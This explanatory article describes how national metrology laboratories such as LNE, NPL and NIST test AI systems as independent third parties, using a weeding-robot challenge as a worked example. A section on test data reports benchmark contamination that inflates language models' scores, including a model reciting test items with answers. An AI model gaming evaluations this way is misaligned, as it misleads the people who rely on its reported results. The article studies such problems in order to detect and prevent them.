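# How national metrology laboratories test AI systems as independent third parties

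## What national metrology laboratories are and how they came to test AI

Metrology is the science of measurement. A national metrology laboratory keeps a country's measurement standards and develops new methods of measuring. When a factory checks its scales, the chain of checks leads back to such a laboratory. Several of these laboratories now also work on artificial intelligence. The Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE) in France has tested speech transcription software, medical devices and weeding robots. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States has evaluated speech and face recognition for decades. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in the United Kingdom has led a new Centre for AI Measurement since 2026.

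In its position paper *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, NPL argues that these institutes, which maintain measurement standards such as the kilogram, are suited to this work because they know how to quantify uncertainty and can work across a whole industry because they compete with nobody in it. NPL is itself such an institute and has an interest in making this case, but it also concedes that metrology is thorough and therefore slow, that the institutes have far less money and staff than a large technology company, and that most of them lack expertise in the social effects of AI.

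### Measurement, by way of a hardness test

Take the hardness of a piece of steel. In the Vickers test, a technician presses a diamond pyramid into the metal with a known force, lifts it, and measures the two diagonals of the square dent under a microscope. The hardness number is

HV = 0.1891 × F / d²

where F is the force in newtons and d the average diagonal in millimetres. A force of 98.07 newtons and a diagonal of 0.3045 millimetres give a hardness of 200.

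Metrologists first define the quantity they are measuring. Here it is only the steel's resistance to this diamond under this force. Pressing a steel ball into the same metal gives a number on a different scale, which converts only roughly into the first.

The number also needs traceability, an unbroken chain of comparisons from the instrument back to a national standard. The technician's laboratory has checked its force gauge against a more accurate one and its microscope against a more accurate ruler, and those were checked the same way, up to the units of the international system. The laboratory usually also tests a reference block of known hardness.

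The laboratory then estimates the measurement uncertainty, the range within which the true value probably lies. The edge of a dent is blurry, so the technician may misread the diagonal. Reading it three thousandths of a millimetre too long, an error of 1%, lowers the result by about four points, because the formula squares the diagonal. After allowing for the force gauge and for differences between spots on the steel as well, the laboratory might report a hardness of 200 ± 6. A customer who needs at least 195 can see from this range that the steel may be too soft, which the figure of 200 alone would not have shown.

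A fair amount of this carries over to AI that transcribes speech. The usual measure, according to LNE's *Evaluating artificial intelligence* (2018), is the word error rate. The software's output is compared with a human annotator's transcript, and the number of words it got wrong, left out or added is divided by the number of words in that transcript. If the transcript has 1,000 words and the software got 60 wrong, left out 25 and added 15, the rate is 10%. As with hardness, the procedure defines the quantity. A group conversation is harder to transcribe than a speech, so the same software will have a higher error rate on it.

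Traceability carries over less well to AI because there is no international unit of correct transcription, so the chain of comparisons ends with the annotators, who can disagree. The range of conditions is also far wider than for a steel sample. Guillaume Avrin, then head of AI evaluation at LNE, told the French magazine ActuIA in about 2021 that measuring intelligent systems calls for a "soft" metrology, more attentive to robustness than to performance. Unlike an ordinary machine, whose designers fixed its job in advance, an AI system has to cope with varying situations, and the laboratory has to describe that variation as well as count the errors.

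### Who tests, and how much they see

A first party is a supplier testing its own product. A second party is the buyer or user, such as a hospital trying out dictation software before signing a contract. A third party is an evaluator that is neither and has no stake in the product. Developers can still pay a third party for its work, and some pay LNE.

Tests also differ in how much of the system the tester can see. In a black-box test, the tester feeds the system inputs and sees only the outputs. In a grey-box test, the developer also discloses some processing steps or intermediate results, such as the words a voice assistant recognised before it answered. In a white-box test, the tester can examine the code, the training data, or the model weights, which are the numbers the system learned in training.

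"Black box" also has a second meaning. In the ActuIA interview, Avrin used it for a system whose workings are physically or logically inaccessible, or that no human can understand. A laboratory can run a black-box test on a program whose code is public, while a large neural network may remain a black box in Avrin's sense even to someone who has all its weights. Avrin responded to the worry about such systems with the example of the hardness test. Engineers measure a material's hardness when they cannot calculate it from its chemical composition, and LNE takes a similar approach to AI.

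### Five jobs that people confuse

Testing measures how a system performs on particular data under particular conditions, for example how many errors it makes. Certification is a third party's written attestation that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. A certifier may rely on tests or work largely from documents and audits. Accreditation is an authorised body's formal recognition that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial. That body is Cofrac in France and UKAS in the United Kingdom. Regulation means setting legal requirements and enforcing them, if necessary by keeping a product off the market. Research in this field means developing the metrics, data sets and procedures used in the other four activities.

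| Job | LNE | NPL | NIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing AI systems | Yes, as a paid service and in public campaigns | Yes, in some fields, such as face recognition for the police | Yes, in evaluations open to many developers |
| Certification in AI | Yes, of development processes and management systems | No | No |
| Accreditation | No | No | Yes, of laboratories, through its programme NVLAP |
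| Regulation | No | No | No |
| Research on methods | Yes | Yes | Yes |

LNE is unusual in both testing and certifying. It certifies the process by which a company develops its AI, and offers certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Avrin presented this combination of roles as a strength. NPL is willing to test and validate systems throughout their development and use, but thinks ongoing conformity assessment, which checks that an algorithm still meets its requirements, is probably outside a metrology institute's remit. It thinks dedicated organisations or regulators who know the field in question should do that job.

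None of the three laboratories can ban an AI product. NIST's best-known document on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary guidance. When a laboratory finds that a system performs badly, any consequence has to come from a buyer who decides against it, a certifier who refuses to certify it, or an authority with legal powers.

### Who owns the laboratories and who pays

All three belong to the state, though in different ways. LNE is an *établissement public à caractère industriel et commercial* under French law, a public body that trades, and is attached to the ministry responsible for industry. It sells its tests, and small European companies can get a discount subsidised by the EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities programme. LNE also receives public money for individual projects. In February 2021 it announced government funding for LEIA, a general platform for evaluating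 AI.

NPL was founded in 1900 and is a public corporation. The government took ownership of its operating company on 1 January 2015, according to the government's papers on the *Future operation of the National Physical Laboratory (NPL)*. NPL's revenue rose from £156.1 million in 2023 to £180.0 million in 2024, according to its *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the year ended 31 December 2024* (2025). Part of its work comes from the National Measurement System, the government programme that maintains the country's measurement infrastructure. It also works for companies, and gives some small firms up to 20 days of its specialists' time for free.

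It has become less clear which department owns NPL. The accounts and NPL's *Corporate information* page name the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as sole owner. But in July 2026 the government announced that it would abolish that department, and it is splitting the department's duties among three others, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) notice. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) fact sheet assigns the science and technology base to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. That department is therefore likely to take over ownership of NPL, though the fact sheet does not mention the laboratory.

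NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce. Congress provides most of its budget, and other federal agencies pay for some of its evaluations.

State ownership separates the laboratories from the companies that sell AI, but less so from governments, which also buy and use AI. Avrin listed the French interior and armed forces ministries among LNE's partners and customers, alongside Airbus, Thales and Facebook. NPL has tested face recognition for British police forces.

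### From speech transcripts to a Centre for AI Measurement

NIST was the first of the three to test AI. In the late 1980s it began scoring speech recognition systems for research programmes funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Each team ran its software on the same recordings, and NIST, which had no entry of its own, scored the results. It extended the approach to recognising speakers by voice, and from the early 2000s it tested commercial suppliers' face recognition algorithms.

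LNE followed in 2008. Avrin told ActuIA that the work began on guidance from the public authorities, in connection with "specific sovereignty issues". The early work was mostly on language: transcription, translation, finding names in text, and identifying who is speaking when. It also covered voice comparison for forensic use. In 2017 LNE built two tools for testing transcription. Datomatic organises recordings and transcripts into a reference database, and Evalomatic compares a system's output with that database.

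LNE then turned to robots, which it could not test with a database alone. For the ROSE challenge, planned for 2018 to 2022, LNE and the agricultural research institute IRSTEA compared competing robots that weed between the plants in a crop row, with the aim of reducing herbicide use. LNE also tested a humanoid robot, the HRP-2, in a climatic chamber to see whether its performance held up as conditions changed. It worked on simulation for autonomous vehicles, which can meet an almost unlimited number of situations. Some of the obstacle courses in its robot laboratory today follow NIST designs.

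By then LNE had political backing. On 28 March 2018 the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani published a report on AI strategy for the French government. By LNE's account, the Villani mission proposed to widen the laboratory's responsibilities and recognise it as the "competent authority in the evaluation of artificial intelligence systems". LNE described a more modest role than a regulator's, in which it would develop reference systems for certifying AI and so help others write standards and regulations. The government has since created a national AI evaluation institute, INESIA, which divides technical coordination among LNE and three other public bodies.

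Avrin counted more than 950 evaluations of AI systems between 2008 and about 2021, and by 2026 LNE reported a total of more than 1,500. The average rose from roughly 70 a year in the first period to 110 a year since. Neither total comes with a definition of one evaluation, so they are a better sign of experience than of output. LNE had only about fifteen in-house AI specialists in 2021, so presumably many of the 950 were quick runs of a program over data that LNE had already prepared, and few took as much work as a season of robot trials.

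NPL came to AI through research. It has worked on European projects about algorithms that read electrocardiograms and mammograms, and on one about classifying pollen. It also helped found the AI Standards Hub with the British Standards Institution and the Alan Turing Institute. In January 2026 the government announced that NPL would lead a Centre for AI Measurement to develop sounder methods for AI assurance, the work of finding and reducing an AI system's risks before they do harm. The Centre comes out of the £11 million *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), and the procurement notice on Find a Tender (2026) puts the contract at £10.5 million before tax, nearly all of that sum. NPL got the contract by direct award, without a competition. It runs for four years from April 2026 and is worth about £2.6 million a year, only 1.5% of the laboratory's 2024 revenue.

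With that money, the Centre is to research evaluation methods, with a focus on highly capable AI systems, help companies develop assurance products, and share knowledge across the sector. Metrology News' *UK Launches Centre for AI Measurement at NPL to Drive Trustworthy AI* also lists training, consultancy and testbeds. These activities make the Centre closer to an institute that develops methods than to a testing laboratory like LNE. NPL's position paper describes an on-demand service for customers who want evidence about an AI system as something still to be developed.

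Other national laboratories have joined the discussion of standards. Duncan's *How National Metrology Institutes build confidence in AI* lists Germany's Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt and Korea's Research Institute of Standards and Science as speakers on the subject at a summit in March 2025. Speaking about standards is different from testing a supplier's product, so this is weak evidence that either institute is a counterpart of LNE.

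NPL scheduled the Centre's official launch for 10 November 2026. Two months before that date, it opened a call for evidence to help decide which testing problems to take up first. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, urged people to respond and pointed out that a test may establish how a system performed on one set of data, but organisations use the same system with different data, workflows and levels of human oversight, so each needs to know how far the result applies to its own case.

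## Deciding what to test: the task, the conditions of use and the client's question

Before a laboratory can count an AI system's errors, it has to settle what the system is for, where people will use it and what counts as an error. In LNE's order of work, described in *Review of Challenge Initiatives* (Avrin, 2020), evaluators define the tasks, identify the influencing factors, choose the metrics and prepare the test environment, then collect data and the correct answers. An influencing factor is a condition, such as light or weather, that changes how well the system performs. agrifoodTEF, the farming branch of the EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities, also wants the environment, protocol and metrics settled before testing starts, but in whatever order suits the customer.

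The weeding robots of the ROSE challenge make a good worked example, because LNE published the protocol in detail.

### The task

A weeding robot has to tell crop from weed and destroy the weed. *Validation de méthodologies d’évaluation de solutions de désherbage autonomes* (Regnier, Avrin et al., 2021) describes how LNE and the agricultural institute INRAE turned this work into three test tasks. All three cover a strip 10 centimetres wide along the crop row, where weeds grow close to the crop. The crops were maize and beans, and the organisers sowed four weeds among them: wild mustard, chamomile, ryegrass and goosefoot.

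In the detection task, the robot drove along a row taking pictures, and its software marked each plant as crop or weed. In the weeding task, the organisers put coloured plastic discs at the foot of the plants, yellow for weeds and blue for crops, so that they could assess a robot's weeding tool even if its plant recognition was poor. The overall task had no discs, so the robot had to find the weeds, decide which to destroy, including whether to leave a weed alone because it grew too close to a bean, and then destroy the ones it had chosen.

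LNE later used the same split in a general method for METRICS, a European project it coordinated. According to LNE's research report (2023), the project ran robot competitions in health care, infrastructure inspection, manufacturing and farming, with 30 robots in 2023 alone. The evaluators tested each function separately and then the whole job, because good components can still work badly together.

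### Conditions of use and influencing factors

The conditions of use are the situations in which the system is meant to work. Avrin told ActuIA that an evaluator should write these down together with the contraindications, which are situations in which nobody should use the system. For a weeding robot, the conditions of use might be maize and beans, from the seedling stage onwards, by day or night. A contraindication might be waterlogged soil.

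The evaluator then lists what could change the result within those conditions. Regnier and colleagues list eight factors for ROSE:

- how the plot was prepared and managed
- the density and distribution of the plants
- their growth stage
- temperature, humidity and wind
- light and solar radiation
- soil moisture and temperature
- leaf wetness and evaporation
- the clay content of the soil

Some of these conditions are known to affect real machines. *A Weeding Robot for Seedling Removal* (2024) reports that strong sunlight sometimes overexposed the camera's images and that clutter on the ground also disturbed detection.

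Listing a factor is much easier than testing its effect. *Performance evaluation of autonomous weeding robots* (Régnier, 2019) gives an earlier version of the list, with seven factors, and notes which ones the organisers could control and which they would test for robustness. They planned to test robustness to three of them (brightness, plant density and distribution, and growth stage) but only to record the weather and soil moisture. Such records can show that a robot did badly on a wet day, but not whether the wetness caused it, since other things also differed that day.

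The pandemic made this worse by pushing the 2020 campaign from early summer to October. Regnier and colleagues concede that the different weather made the results harder to interpret. Virginie Barbosa, a project manager at LNE, wrote in a presentation about the challenge that evaluators can draw up the best plan and control many parameters, but they can't control the weather.

### Why nobody can test every combination

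Factors also interact. Low sun may be harmless on dry soil but produce glare on wet soil. Suppose an evaluator picks six factors and divides each into four levels. The weed species and growth stages below come from ROSE, and the other levels are invented for illustration.

| Influencing factor | Four levels |
| --- | --- |
| Weed species | Wild mustard, chamomile, ryegrass, goosefoot |
| Growth stage | Just emerged, seedling, a few leaves, advanced |
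| Light | Overcast, low sun, high sun, lamps at night |
| Soil surface | Dry, damp, wet, waterlogged |
| Weeds per metre of row | 10, 20, 30, 40 |
| Ground clutter | None, stones, straw, dead leaves |

There are 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. Testing one a day in the field would take more than eleven years, even if the right weather came on the right day. Taking photographs is quicker, but people still have to label the plants in them. In ROSE, annotators labelled 250 images for each robot. At 250 for each combination, they would have to label just over a million. Stéphane Jourdain, who heads LNE's medical environment testing division, said in DirectIndustry's *France's Plans for AI Evaluation* in 2024 that an evaluation needs at least thousands of images, but that the number is limited because an agronomist has to label them.

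The evaluator therefore has to sample, and needs some way of expressing how much of the field of use the sample reaches. Avrin said that LNE uses coverage rates for this, without giving a formula. The simplest version is

coverage rate = combinations present in the test data / combinations within the conditions of use

If 250 images happen to contain 230 different combinations, the coverage rate is 230 / 4,096, or 5.6%.

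This figure depends heavily on the total number of combinations. Suppose the supplier declares waterlogged soil and advanced weeds to be contraindications. Two of the factors drop to three levels, which leaves 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 2,304 combinations. If all 230 combinations in the test data lie within the narrower range, coverage rises to 10% without any new images. The exclusions may be reasonable, since a heavy robot can sink in mud, but LNE warns on its website that a developer "will be tempted to reduce" the evaluation to the cases most convincing for the product. Readers therefore need the list of exclusions to interpret a coverage rate.

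In pairwise sampling, the evaluator makes sure that every level of one factor appears at least once with every level of each other factor. For example, at least one test must combine low sun with wet soil, and at least one must combine ryegrass with straw, but no test has to include all four. Six factors form 15 pairs, each with 16 combinations of levels, so there are 240 pairings to cover. Each test covers 15 of them, one for each pair of factors. At least 16 tests are needed, because any two factors have 16 pairings and a test can cover only one of those. Known designs cover all 240 in 25 tests or fewer. A 25-test design of this kind has 100% pairwise coverage but includes only 0.6% of the full combinations.

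The method works well if most failures come from one condition or from two acting together. It can miss a failure that needs three, such as low sun on wet soil hiding ryegrass that has only just emerged. There are 1,280 combinations of three conditions, and 25 tests can cover at most 500 of them. A plant recogniser may also get one ryegrass seedling right and the next one wrong under the same conditions, whereas a bug in ordinary software usually causes the same failure every time. The evaluator therefore learns very little from one image per combination. Using 40 images for each of the 25 combinations would take 1,000 images, four times as many as ROSE used per robot.

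In ROSE, by contrast, Regnier and colleagues had all the robots photograph the same plot within a short time, so that the weather was nearly the same for each, and drew the 250 images at random from what each robot had collected. This was fair to the teams, but it meant that light, one of the factors that matter most, varied little within any one session. Keeping conditions constant makes sense for ranking robots, but a farmer who wants to know when a robot will fail needs tests under varied conditions.

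Simulation can add conditions that did not arise in the field. Avrin acknowledged that any simulation simplifies reality, so evaluators have to balance completeness against realism.

### The metric

For some tasks a suitable metric already exists. Jourdain gave the error rates of language processing as an example, and said that images often require new definitions. For detection, ROSE used the Estimated Global Error Rate, or EGER:

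EGER = (C + F + M) / N

N is the number of plants human annotators found in the images. F is the number of plants the software reported where the annotators found none, and M is the number it missed. C is the penalty for confusing a crop with a weed, which is two points per plant, the same as for one missed plant plus one false detection.

Suppose the images contain 1,000 plants. The software misses 40, reports 30 that are not there and misidentifies 25. Its EGER is (2 × 25 + 30 + 40) / 1,000, or 12%.

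That formula treats mistaking a bean for a weed and mistaking a weed for a bean as equally serious, with a two-point penalty for each. In the field, however, the first mistake can destroy a bean plant, while the second leaves a weed standing. Two robots with an EGER of 12% could therefore differ greatly in value to a farmer. Regnier and colleagues reduced this problem by also reporting results separately for crops and weeds. In the weeding task, they measured the percentage of weeds destroyed and the percentage of crop plants preserved.

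A customer can also ask for a narrower measure. agrifoodTEF's *Design of evaluation metrics for digital testing*, which describes a service by Italian and Spanish universities, gives the example of a customer who wants to know how often the software mistakes chamomile for beans. This figure would be of little use for ranking robots in general, but it might matter more than the EGER to a bean grower with chamomile in the field.

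### Does it meet the specification, and does it solve the problem?

Whether 12% is good enough depends on what the user needs. *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025, NPL report MS 62) distinguishes verification, which checks whether developers built the system to its specification, from validation, which checks whether it meets the user's requirements, that is, whether it solves the right problem.

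In their medical example, a clinician requires a certain level of accuracy, and testing whether the model reaches it is validation. The clinician may also require explanations. The specification covers how the system produces them, and checking that it produces them correctly is verification.

The robot shows how a system can pass one check and fail the other. Suppose its specification requires the software to find 90% of the weeds and the tool to destroy 90% of the weeds it attacks. If the robot achieves exactly these rates, it passes verification. In the field, it destroys about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the weeds, if the two kinds of failure are independent. It therefore doesn't meet the needs of a farmer who wants 85% of the weeds destroyed.

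The same measurement can serve either purpose, depending on who set the threshold. Without a threshold, it only allows comparison, which was the main purpose of ROSE. But LNE and INRAE came closer to the farmer's question by keeping a reference plot that they weeded with herbicide, the method the robots are supposed to replace.

### Is a "soft" metrology needed?

Avrin claims that AI needs a "soft" metrology, with robustness ahead of performance. Comparing two hypothetical robots, each tested equally under the four kinds of light in the table, helps to judge this claim. One has an error rate of 12% in all four. The other has 4% in three and 36% in low sun. Both average 12%, so an evaluator who reported only the average would hide the most useful finding, which is that the second robot is better for a farmer who can avoid mornings and evenings but bad for one who cannot.

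Avrin could back the claim with practical experience, since the weaknesses that LNE kept finding in AI systems included poor robustness to changes in weather and to rare events. Avrin compared a human driving test, which takes thirty minutes, with the thousands of kilometres required of an autonomous vehicle. Examiners can assume that a person who drives well in one street will cope in the next, but they have much less reason to assume this of a machine, so the size and variety of its test matter more. NPL's report describes a similar test for what it calls adaptability, in which the evaluator compares a model's performance on data sets with different characteristics. METRICS varied the physical conditions in a similar way by adding a second test field, with different soil, near Milan.

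However, calling robustness "soft" is misleading. Robustness is performance measured again under other conditions, so the evaluator needs more error rates and enough data to make each one reliable. Robustness also can't always come first, because a robot with a 40% error rate in every kind of light would be extremely robust but too inaccurate to be useful to a farmer. Avrin (2023) returned to the subject in *Artificial intelligence evaluation* and listed performance, robustness and explainability together without ranking them.

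LNE's practice also fell short of the slogan. The main detection metric in ROSE was an overall error rate, and the organisers planned robustness tests for fewer than half of the factors they listed. Avrin acknowledged in the ActuIA interview that a metrology going beyond the current error rates was still "to be set up". The slogan is sound advice about where a laboratory should spend its effort, but it is less convincing as a description of a new kind of measurement, since ordinary metrologists also check how temperature or humidity affects their results.

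### The test plan

The evaluator writes all these choices into a test plan before the official test. Barbosa and Da Costa (2019), in *Le Challenge ROSE*, say that the plan has to make measurements repeatable, treat all participants equally and make their results comparable. To meet these requirements, the ROSE organisers had to decide how small a weed could be and still count, how many discs to place between two crop plants and how far from the crop to put them. Two people counted the plants independently, and a third stepped in if the counts differed by more than 10%.

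LNE and INRAE tried out the plan in two dry runs, in 2018 and 2019, before the campaigns that counted, and changed the weed density after those runs. They kept adapting the plan throughout the challenge as the robots improved. This kept the test relevant, but it makes progress from year to year harder to judge, because a better score may partly reflect a different test.

The teams helped write the plan, took part in meetings about the plots and metrics, and could ask for red discs instead of yellow ones. They received daily pictures of the plots and chose the day their robot would work. This is reasonable, because farmers also choose when to weed, and a team is more likely to accept a bad result from a test it agreed to. But the score reflects how well the robot works when an expert team chooses the day, and a farmer who has to book a contractor for a fixed date may get worse results.

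### What the client wants to know

In a commercial test, the client has much more influence than the ROSE teams had. agrifoodTEF's *Evaluation of AI solutions performance based on testing datasets* describes a service in which LNE holds several technical meetings with the client, then adapts the data, procedure and metrics to the client's needs.

Those needs depend on the client. Jourdain told DirectIndustry that some companies come to LNE because an evaluation by a trusted third party gives them a competitive edge. Others want to compare AI systems before buying one. The maker of a weeding robot might ask how well it recognises maize seedlings in good light, and get an accurate, favourable result. A grower who needs to know which of three robots works best for beans on stony soil can learn almost nothing from that result. Public funders usually want to know whether a technology is improving,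 so they need the same test repeated every year.

A client's requirements can make a test harder to run. The public funders of ROSE insisted on open fields and real plants, which made the test more realistic but took away much of the organisers' control over conditions.

The client's choice matters most for safety. Jourdain said that a robot can do its job well and still be dangerous, but where no law requires a safety test, "we can't insist that they test their AI for safety". Most clients come to find out how well the system does its job.

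One of the four ROSE teams, WeedElec, was developing a robot that kills weeds with high-voltage electricity. The measurements Regnier and colleagues describe include weeds destroyed, crops preserved, speed of work, energy use and degree of automation. None of these would show whether the robot stops when a child or a dog walks into the row. If the client doesn't ask about this, the laboratory can report correct performance figures without finding out whether the robot is dangerous.

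Leaving safety out of the test can also make a product look better than it is. A robot that slows down whenever something moves nearby will cover less ground per hour than one that does not. If the laboratory measures speed but not safety, the more careful robot scores worse, and a buyer comparing the two may choose the more dangerous one.

Readers can easily miss the gap because a respected laboratory's name suggests a thorough examination. The agrifoodTEF page makes this mistake more likely with its promise that having LNE test a system ensures that it "meets the highest standards of safety and performance". The advertised service compares a system's outputs with reference data. This can reveal dangerous recognition errors, but it cannot establish that a robot with blades or electrodes is safe to work beside, so Jourdain's account is more believable than the page's.

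NPL's report recommends that evaluators begin their results with the purpose of the system and of the evaluation, followed by the scope and the functions they tested. A careful reader can then notice that safety is missing. It would help other readers more if the laboratory also listed what the client chose to leave out, for instance "no test with people or animals in the row".

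## Building test data the developer has not seen

Once the test plan is settled, the laboratory needs test items, such as photographs or recordings, each with an agreed correct answer. The developer must not have trained the system on any of them. A program that only stored 250 labelled photographs of maize and weeds would make no errors on those photographs but could not tell maize from weeds in photographs of another field.

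Adel and colleagues explain that developers usually guard against this by splitting their data into a training set, from which the system learns, a validation set, with which they adjust its settings, and a test set for the final check. A system that does well on the training set but badly on new data has overfitted, meaning it has learned the particular examples rather than the task. The final check is reliable only if the test set stayed unused until then, and an outsider who sees only the finished system has to take the developer's word for that. Avrin told ActuIA that the evaluator's data must be physically and logically separate from the developer's data and must take precedence over it.

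### What contamination does to a score

Contamination means that test items have reached the training data. Its effect is easy to work out in the simplest case, where the system recalls every leaked answer:

reported score = c + (1 − c) × s

Here c is the share of test items that leaked, and s is the share of unfamiliar items that the system gets right. If s is 60% and c is 30%, the reported score is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%. A competitor that gets 68% right without having seen any of the items would rank below it.

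*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect by contaminating a model on purpose. The researchers trained one copy of a small language model on 15,000 clean examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six complete benchmarks, which are public test sets. The contaminated copy averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, against 42.5% for the clean one. A third, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, reached 61.2%. Fewer than 4,000 leaked examples therefore produced more than half the improvement that came from using eighty times as many clean examples. Recall was far from perfect, though, as the leak raised the score on one mathematics competition from 22% to 40% and left the score on another unchanged.

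Contamination can also happen by accident, because companies train language models on text from the web, where benchmark questions and answers circulate. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing. Some wrote out other questions from the same test set, with answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, with their reference solutions, and copied a typing error, "examble".

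The researchers then recalculated the scores with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which took it from first place to last. This correction is harsh, because the model might have solved some of the leaked items anyway. In the example above, it would turn the reported 72% into 42%, well below the true 60%. ERNIE's real ability probably lies between its two averages, and the next-lowest model scored 75.03, so ERNIE may not deserve last place. On HumanEval, however, its score fell from 100 to 3.66, so its perfect result there is almost no evidence that it can program.

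Evaluators can't count on detecting contamination after it has happened. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable detection method. A model that recites a test item word for word has almost certainly seen it, but this check can miss models that have seen the item and don't recite it. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that deleting exact copies from the training data is not enough, because paraphrases, fragments of solutions and discussions of the questions can remain.

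A weeding robot isn't trained on the whole web, but its test data can still overlap with its training data. A robot that takes two pictures a second photographs the same seedling several times. If the developer shuffles all the pictures before splitting them, nearly identical views of one plant end up in both the training set and the test set. Splitting the data by field instead of by picture avoids this.

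### Checking the reference data

Data the developer has not seen can still be bad. Adel and colleagues also apply their distinction between validation and verification to test data, asking "is it the right data?" and "is the data right?"

Good test data are representative, which for Avrin means both complete and realistic. Coverage rates measure completeness, but the proportions of different cases matter too. Adel and colleagues give the example of brain scans for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. Few people have a brain scan without a medical reason, so a collection of scans may contain far more ill people than healthy ones. Suppose a system detects 90% of the ill and correctly clears 80% of the healthy. In a test set where 80% of the people are ill, 95% of those the system flags have the disease. If a health service used the system to screen a population where 10% are ill, only 33% of those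 flagged would have the disease.

To keep test data realistic, Avrin wants evaluators to check that the sensors and processing steps used to produce it match those of the system in use. Sharp photographs from a camera on a tripod would overstate the performance of a robot whose own camera shakes as it drives.

People then have to annotate the data by supplying the correct answers. Avrin listed several ways to check their work: examine all the annotations or a random sample, let several annotators vote, or calculate how often annotators agree with each other and with their own earlier answers.

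Avrin didn't name a formula for agreement. A common one is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck. Suppose two agronomists label the same 200 seedlings:

| | Second agronomist: weed | Second agronomist: crop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First agronomist: weed | 10 | 10 |
| First agronomist: crop | 10 | 170 |

They agree on 180 seedlings, or 90%. But each of them called 10% of the seedlings weeds, and two people who did that at random would still agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%. Kappa is

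κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which gives (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Perfect agreement would give 1, and agreement no better than chance would give 0. The low figure reflects a real problem that the 90% hides: of the 30 seedlings that at least one agronomist called a weed, they disagreed on 20. The evaluator should bring in a third expert or write clearer instructions before scoring any robot against these labels.

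Label errors also limit how finely a test can distinguish good systems. If 3% of the final labels are wrong, a perfect plant recogniser will appear to be wrong 3% of the time, and a gap of one percentage point between two good systems may come from the labels alone. Even a kappa near 1 doesn't prove the labels are right, because maize and ryegrass are both grasses and two agronomists could make the same mistake about a very young plant. Letting the plant grow until its species is obvious would settle the matter, but that takes weeks.

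Evaluators also look for outliers, items that differ sharply from the rest, and decide whether to keep, correct or delete each one. They can delete a black photograph taken with the lens cap on, but they should keep one that low sun has almost bleached white if farmers will use the robot in low sun, even if the robot does badly on it. Evaluators should make these decisions before seeing any scores, since afterwards it would be easy to delete the items on which a client's robot did badly.

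### LNE's two sources of data

Jourdain told DirectIndustry that LNE typically acquires new data for its tests. The client usually has plenty of data and would be the simplest source, but LNE treats such data critically because the supplier's choices or intentions may have biased them. LNE can pay specialist firms for access to databases, or use data from publicly funded European projects, although Jourdain warned that these may be out of date within six months. Medical data are harder to get because of patient confidentiality.

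Avrin described two approaches, depending on how rare the data are. For common things such as people, animals and road signs, Avrin suggested building reference databases independently of any developer, and called these "standards for AI". The face images NPL used to test police systems are also this kind of data. A reference database takes a long time to build and costs a lot, but a laboratory can use it to test many systems and compare them fairly. It becomes less useful with repeated testing, because developers who get detailed feedback over many rounds can adapt to a test set they have never seen.

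When data are rare, evaluators may be unable to build a test set the developer has not seen. The developer of a system that diagnoses a rare disease may hold almost all the relevant scans in the world. Avrin said the evaluator then needs access to scans that the developer didn't use in training, and can alter them to reduce bias and expose overfitting. Evaluators can add noise, simulated rain or the effects of a faulty sensor. They can also rotate or invert images, or use another AI system to generate unusual cases.

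This second approach is much weaker. The evaluator depends on the developer's records to know which scans stayed out of training, and the developer may have held back the easy scans. An auditor can check the records, and LNE's certification of development processes examines whether training and test data differed. But an audit can't add scans from patients the developer never had. If an evaluator makes ten altered copies of each of 60 patients' scans, the test set grows to 600 images but still covers only 60 patients, perhaps all from one hospital.

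Altering the items doesn't reliably undo contamination either. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an experiment that changed the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. One model's success rate fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and another's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the new versions were harder, but the method makes sense for these tasks because a memorised solution no longer fits a changed task. Adding noise to a scan or rotating it, however, doesn't change the diagnosis, so a system that memorised the original may still recognise it and give the right answer. Developers also often train on altered copies to make their systems more robust.

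Some alterations make the data unrealistic. A mirror image of a chest X-ray shows the heart on the wrong side, which is very rare in real patients, so a system that fails on it may still work well in a hospital.

### Sequestered data and NIST's AITE

Sequestered data are test data that the evaluator keeps from developers so that nobody can train on them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the usual choice in running such a test. Either the company sends its model to the evaluator and risks its intellectual property, or the evaluator sends the test questions to the company and risks losing their secrecy. NIST took the first approach in a 2019 evaluation of software that detects activities in video, running the developers' systems on sequestered data using its own hardware.

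*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a way to test a model without either side revealing confidential material to the other. In the pilot, Google DeepMind's Gemini ran inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents the operator can't read. The evaluators, AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see their questions or the model's responses. Google DeepMind and OpenMined, which develops the software, both have an interest in promoting this method. The method solves only the confidentiality problem and does not correct questions that have wrong reference answers.

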